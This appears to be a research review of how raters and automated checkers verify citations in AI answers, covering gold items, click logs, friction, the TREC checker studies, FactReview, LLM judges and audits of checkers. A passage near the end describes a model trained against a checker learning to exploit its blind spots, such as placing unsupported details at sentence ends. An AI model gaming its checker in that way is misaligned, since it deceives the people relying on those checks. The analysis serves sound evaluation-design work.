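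The researchers suggest that learning a new tool, with about 20 minutes per task, left participants with less attention for editing. A rater who used the same screen for weeks would no longer have that problem. But editing is much more work than voting. A sceptical rater can reject an answer with one click, so lower trust might affect votes even though it didn't affect edits. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the tools. Those people may have been more like hurried raters than the remaining 26 were.

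The system being judged may also pick an extract that makes its answer look good. PaperTrail reduces this risk by listing the papers' claims that the answer left out, but its software can miss some. In one test, it found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked.

Adding the sentences on either side of an extract wouldn't always help. Walden and colleagues found that when a Wikipedia claim needed evidence from several sentences, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. A company could use a separate program to pick the extract and search for the strongest passage against the claim, but the rater would then depend on the program's choice of passages.

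### Gold items with planted errors

A company could make a gold item that tests whether raters check sources by taking an answer with good citations and changing a link or a figure so that one citation no longer supports its claim.

Gold items make audits cheap, which lowers the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile for raters. In the earlier example, where a check cost the rater $1.55, the penalty had to exceed about $390. If one item in ten contained a planted error, the penalty would only have to exceed $15.50.

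Planting that many errors gets expensive when raters do a lot of work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would get ten gold items, and one who provides 2,500 would get 50, or one in every 50 items. With planted errors at that lower rate, the penalty would have to exceed $77.50. The rule is meant for estimating a worker's quality, so it may supply too few gold items to encourage checking.

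Even a careful rater can miss a planted error. A rater who checks two of an answer's 12 citations at random has a one-in-six chance of checking the bad one. Suppose careful raters catch 60% of planted errors, and raters who never open a source catch 10% by noticing that a claim sounds odd. A company that judged raters on a single item would fail 40% of the careful ones. If it used ten items and required raters to catch at least four errors, it would pass about 95% of careful raters and 1% of those who never open a source.

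The type of planted error matters too. Swapping the link is easy to automate, but raters can spot an irrelevant page at a glance. If every planted error were a swapped link, raters would learn to glance at pages and could still miss wrong figures. Raters may also recognise gold items from a small pool and warn one another. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mentions the risk of collusion and describes earlier work on making new gold items automatically from labelled data, with people auditing the changes.

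Gold items suit support judgements better than preference comparisons, which may have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using pairs for which the preferred answer is highly certain. But if one answer is obviously better written, raters can pass without opening a source. A useful gold pair would have two equally well-written answers, one of them with bad citations. According to *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), gold items are also a poor fit for open-ended work such as written feedback, which may need manual review.

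The evidence that gold items work comes from other kinds of crowd work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites a 2011 study in which rewards based on gold items improved workers' accuracy. None of these sources reports a trial with planted unsupported citations.

### Clicks and reading time as quality control

Companies could also use logs to find raters who give verdicts without opening any sources. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes classifying workers by how long they took on tasks and predicting the quality of their work from past performance. These methods help a company decide whose work to accept, but they make raters check more only if raters know about the logs or lose work because of them.

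Time is an imperfect sign of care. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, approved submissions took an average of three minutes, while the overall average was two minutes and 20 seconds. The rejected ones must therefore have averaged about one minute and 40 seconds, which is too small a difference for a simple cut-off to catch most of them. A cut-off could also penalize skilled workers, since Kutlu and colleagues' experienced workers got faster as they did more tasks, yet were slightly more accurate than newcomers.

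Raters can easily game logs once they know what is recorded. A rater can open every link, leave the tabs in the background and vote as before. If a company rewarded raters for opening links, its recorded check rate would rise whether or not anyone read the sources. Logs are more useful when combined with gold items or a requirement to paste a passage from the source. For example, a rater who pastes a sentence from a page they never opened probably got it somewhere else.

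### Adding friction in the right place

Friction is a deliberate obstacle that makes people pause before they act. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects and could press a button to see an AI's answer. In subjects where a short quiz suggested they would do better than the AI, one group also had to read how they compared with it and then confirm that they wanted to see its answer.

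This group asked for the AI's answer significantly less often, and the group's own accuracy didn't change significantly. Requests also fell in biology, where nobody had to confirm them. The message about the AI's performance may have made participants trust it less in general, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the extra click.

The experiment suggests that people do something less often when it takes an extra step, so a confirmation screen before each source would probably reduce checking. The collapsible list in He and Liu's experiments doesn't contradict this, because it hid the preview but left the source itself one click away.

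For raters, the obstacle would have to come before the vote. A site could keep the voting buttons inactive until the rater had opened a source from each answer. That would guarantee two openings per comparison, but the rater could close both pages immediately. Raters would have to do some reading if the buttons became active only after they had selected a supporting sentence from each source or reported that there wasn't one. Collins and colleagues didn't test either arrangement, and the second would work mainly because raters have to provide evidence.

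## Can automated checkers do the checking instead?

Software can open every citation in an answer, including the ones a rater with a five-minute limit would have to skip. Checkers built on language models largely agree with people about which AI systems cite sources well, but they agree much less about whether a particular source supports a particular sentence. Training a model on support verdicts depends on these sentence-level judgements.

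### How an automated check works

A typical checker has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and pair each claim with its citation.
2. Fetch the cited page and extract its text.
3. Search the text for passages that bear on the claim.
4. Give the claim and the passages to a language model, which decides whether they support it.

Each step can go wrong. Suppose the answer about Marrowby continues, "It has stayed at that level since [1]." Out of context, "it" and "that level" are unclear, so the software has to rewrite the sentence as a complete claim about car traffic in the town centre. A bad rewrite can change the meaning.

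A sentence can also contain more than its citation is meant to support. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in academic articles. Its software keeps the part of the sentence that the citation covers, usually the clause just before the marker, and joins separate points with "and" so that the search covers all of them. It also rewrites the claim to begin with "The study". Models sometimes failed to match a phrase such as "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report" to the paper they were checking.

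Trimming a claim can also remove an error before anyone checks it. If the software cut "in the town centre" from the Marrowby claim, the remaining words would match the report's figure for the two streets.

The checker then needs to retrieve the cited page. He and colleagues started with 2,000 pairs of citing and cited articles and retrieved 957 usable pairs by hand. They don't explain why the rest were unusable, so these figures don't show how often websites block access. But any checker needs a rule for pages it can't read, and that rule can change the result. Suppose it can open 80 of 100 cited pages, and 64 of those 80 support their claims. The support rate is 80% if the checker leaves out the unreadable pages, but 64% if it counts them as unsupported. The second rule would also penalise citations to paywalled journals and newspapers, and a model trained on those scores might learn to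 avoid citing them.

Finding the passage is hard for software too. A conventional keyword search, with a second model to reorder the results, found 38% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, given the whole article, found 50% when it searched with the original claim and 64% with the rewritten one. Missing a sentence often does no harm, because articles repeat information. But a checker that found the Marrowby figure for the two streets and missed the figure for the whole centre could approve the wrong claim.

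### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

Researchers have compared automated checkers with people most directly on the last step, deciding whether a source supports a claim. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with TREC's trained human judges on answers from 45 systems. Both were given only a sentence and its first cited passage and chose between full, partial and no support, so the task left out the first three steps.

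For 22 topics, people judged 6,742 sentences from scratch and gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 56% of the time. For another 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's verdict and could change it. Agreement on those 4,165 sentences was 72.1%.

Some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The published percentages imply a kappa of about 0.33 when people judged from scratch and 0.57 when they edited.

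GPT-4o rated the level of support higher than people working from scratch did for 31% of sentences, and lower for 13%. Its mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooking the end of a sentence, and rating a claim as partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage.

The human judges also made mistakes. Some missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seem to have relied on what they already knew. An independent human judge reassessed 537 of the disagreements. On those from the first set of topics, this judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. If GPT-4o and the original judges were correct whenever they agreed, then by the independent judge's standard GPT-4o would have been right about 78% of the time and the original judges about 70%. These estimates rest on one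 person's opinion, but they show that GPT-4o isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human judge.

### Better judgement or deference?

The rise from 56% to 72.1% could mean that GPT-4o's verdict helped people notice things they would have missed, or that they accepted verdicts they would otherwise have disputed. The two sets of topics were different, so part of the rise may not be due to editing.

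The rise was largest for partial support.

| GPT-4o's verdict | People agreed, from scratch | People agreed, when editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Partial support is the hardest verdict to settle, so a suggestion could have the most influence there, whether or not it was right. The independent judge agreed with people who changed GPT-4o's verdict 37% of the time and with GPT-4o 52% of the time. Thakur and colleagues think that people who edited tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made a mistake, but in that case the judge should usually have agreed with the people who changed the verdict.

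That result casts doubt on the changes people made, but it can't show how often they deferred to a wrong verdict. Those cases count as agreements, and the independent judge saw only disagreements.

Experiments on other kinds of labelling give mixed results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in quotations from community meetings. Workers who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The model scored higher when it was graded against the resulting labels. These workers felt more confident but were no faster. Because the labels were matters of interpretation, people may have had less reason to resist a suggestion than they would with a citation.

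In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding a model's sentiment and emotion labels reduced agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. This is evidence against strong deference to the model, but it comes from two annotators, who reviewed 40 text fragments in the first phase.

The 56% is therefore the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and a person agree independently, while the 72.1% measures how often people left GPT-4o's verdict unchanged. A fairer test would randomly assign the same sentences to both conditions and include some deliberately wrong verdicts. For everyday work, a simple precaution is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes, did. Its annotators could still learn from the model's answer, which in several cases included something they had overlooked.

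### Results with newer models

TREC 2025 used longer questions, and its checker was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a reliable substitute for human judges for ranking whole systems, though its scores differed more from human scores on individual questions.

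The 2024 results had the same pattern. When people judged from scratch, their rankings of systems by citation precision and GPT-4o's had a Kendall's tau of 0.88, so both put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Mistakes on single sentences can cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but not when a rater uses a checker's report to choose between two particular answers.

High raw agreement can also be misleading. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave the same labels as people 86.7% of the time when assessing reports meant to help readers decide whether to trust a news story. But kappa was only 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. The judge was grading answers against a set of questions rather than checking citations, but raw agreement on citations could be inflated in the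 same way if most of them were good.

He and colleagues avoided this by using macro F1. F1 combines how many errors of a given kind a checker finds with how many of the errors it flags are real. Macro F1 averages this over the three possible verdicts (accurate, minor error and major error), so a checker that calls everything accurate scores badly. The researchers tested nine language models from 2025 and 2026. With every step automated, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano scored highest, at 0.69, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, at 0.36. When people had prepared both the claim and the evidence, GPT-5 mini still reached only 0.75.

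The test set had 144 citations, all from library and information science. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, and stronger ones may do better. The 2024 and 2026 tests used different texts and measures, so they don't show how much checkers have improved.

### What a cent per citation covers

In August 2026, He and colleagues estimated that their method cost about $0.011 per citation. At $15 an hour, that would pay for less than three seconds of a rater's time. Checking a preference comparison with 24 cited claims would cost about $0.26 with the method, compared with $3.10 for a rater who took 31 seconds per claim.

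Finding the evidence accounts for about $0.01 of the estimate, because the model has to process the whole cited article. Rewriting the claim costs $0.001. The $0.011 total is for a setup where a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by people, gives the verdict, and it excludes the cost of running that classifier. Using GPT-5 nano for the verdict instead adds only $0.0004, and it scored higher in the test (0.69 against 0.60).

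The estimate also assumes that the checker already has the article's text, so it leaves out the cost of getting past a paywall or finding a missing page. It leaves out human review too. If a checker flagged one citation in five and a rater spent 31 seconds on each flag, the review would add about $0.026 per citation, more than twice the cost of the automated check. He and colleagues recommend using the software for screening and having experts review the serious errors it reports.

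### Faster reviews with FactReview

A checker can save time even when a person makes the final decision. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps peer reviewers assess research papers. It extracts a paper's claims, compares them with other publications, works through the mathematics and, where possible, runs the paper's code. It also checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. It then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

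Ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers under three conditions. No student reviewed the same paper twice.

| Help available | Known issues found per paper | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes |
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes |
| FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes |

The time includes reading the report and checking its evidence, but not producing the report. Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, while the 71 minutes of work saved would have cost about $18 at $15 an hour.

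The comparison may favour FactReview because annotators built the list of known issues from claims that its own software had proposed. They removed bad entries and added missing ones, but an issue that the software overlooked was still less likely to be listed. The main results also don't show how many false criticisms the students accepted, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from trusting the report.

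This was peer review, which differs from citation rating. A reviewer looks for any serious problem in one long paper, and checking a sentence about traffic involves nothing like running code. Still, the result suggests that a report with links to evidence can help a person notice problems they would otherwise miss.

FactReview was also tested without human help on 300 papers. It marked 6.8% of flawed or questioned claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex and 29.6% for a single model call. It correctly marked 77.6% of supported claims as supported. Requiring less evidence raised that figure to 84.7%, but also raised the share of flawed or questioned claims it marked as supported to 10.4%. A company that uses a checker has to make the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

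### Judges that never open a source

All of these checkers receive evidence, but an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person, may see only the question and the answers. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges and asked them to consider "appropriate use of citations", although they couldn't open the sources. On SciArena, the judges favoured answers with varied sources more strongly than the human voters did.

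The judges also differed in how they treated citations. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than the other answer, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork, a model trained to judge answers, and by 2.1 points with Llama. The extra citations had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. A company that switched judges could therefore change how many citations its model learned to give.

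Those results are correlations, but Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took pairs of answers from ResearchQA and altered the reference list of one answer at random without changing its text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the altered answer.

In another version, the researchers swapped the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links. A person who opened the links would notice this almost immediately, but the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

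Incorrect past years affected the judges more than future years did, even though a future date is obviously wrong. The judges may have recognised some of the papers or favoured references that looked recent. Either way, they responded to how the list looked and could not check whether it supported the answer. If a company used them to replace raters who skip the sources, the sources would still go unchecked unless the company gave the judges the cited documents, as Hou and colleagues suggest.

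### What people are still needed for

A checker that tests only whether a source supports a claim can approve a claim from a bad source. GopherCite's answer about firemen burning books would pass, because the cited summary of the novel does support it. Someone also has to decide which sources suit the question and whether several of them repeat one another. Software can help with these judgments, but they are separate from checking support.

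People also have to decide what counts as support. The three experts who labelled citations for He and colleagues revised their guidelines over several rounds, but their agreement still reached a kappa of only about 0.75. An automated checker can apply a rule about partial support consistently, but the same rule may not be right for both a film review and a drug dose.

The third job is auditing the checker. If people examine 300 randomly chosen citations that it approved and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals are wrong. This would take 2.6 hours at 31 seconds per citation, or 15 hours at three minutes. The auditors would have to judge each citation before seeing the checker's result, and they would need a second sample, drawn from the citations it rejected, to find false alarms.

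### Does the problem return one level up?

A good checker makes errors rarer among the claims it approves. Suppose 250 of 1,000 claims are bad, and a checker has FactReview's error rates. It would approve 582 good claims and 17 bad ones. An auditor who examined the approved claims would find an error in about one of every 35, compared with one in four without the checker. By the earlier calculation, the penalty for a careless audit would have to be about nine times as large to make the claims worth checking.

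Raters might also stop opening sources if a checker had already marked the claim "supported". Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment clicked fewer links when they had a diagram of the model's uncertainty, and a verdict on the citation itself could reassure raters even more.

Auditing a checker is still a much smaller job than checking every answer. One rater's careful work doesn't correct the verdict of another who skipped a source, but a few hundred careful audits can show how often a checker goes wrong on similar answers. A company could pay a small group by the hour to do these audits, and plant known errors to test whether the auditors were reading the sources.

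The result holds only while the answers stay similar to those tested. If a company rewards a model for passing the checker, training may teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes. For example, a model trained to pass GPT-4o's checks might learn to put unsupported details at the end of a sentence, where GPT-4o sometimes missed them. An audit done before training wouldn't reveal this, so people would have to audit new answers as the model changed.

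A second language model may not be adequate for checking the first one's judgments. Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human judges. On the sentences that people had judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the people. The independent human judge also agreed more with GPT-4o, but with a kappa of only 0.29. Some of the agreement between the two models may therefore come from shared mistakes, which a third model could also miss.
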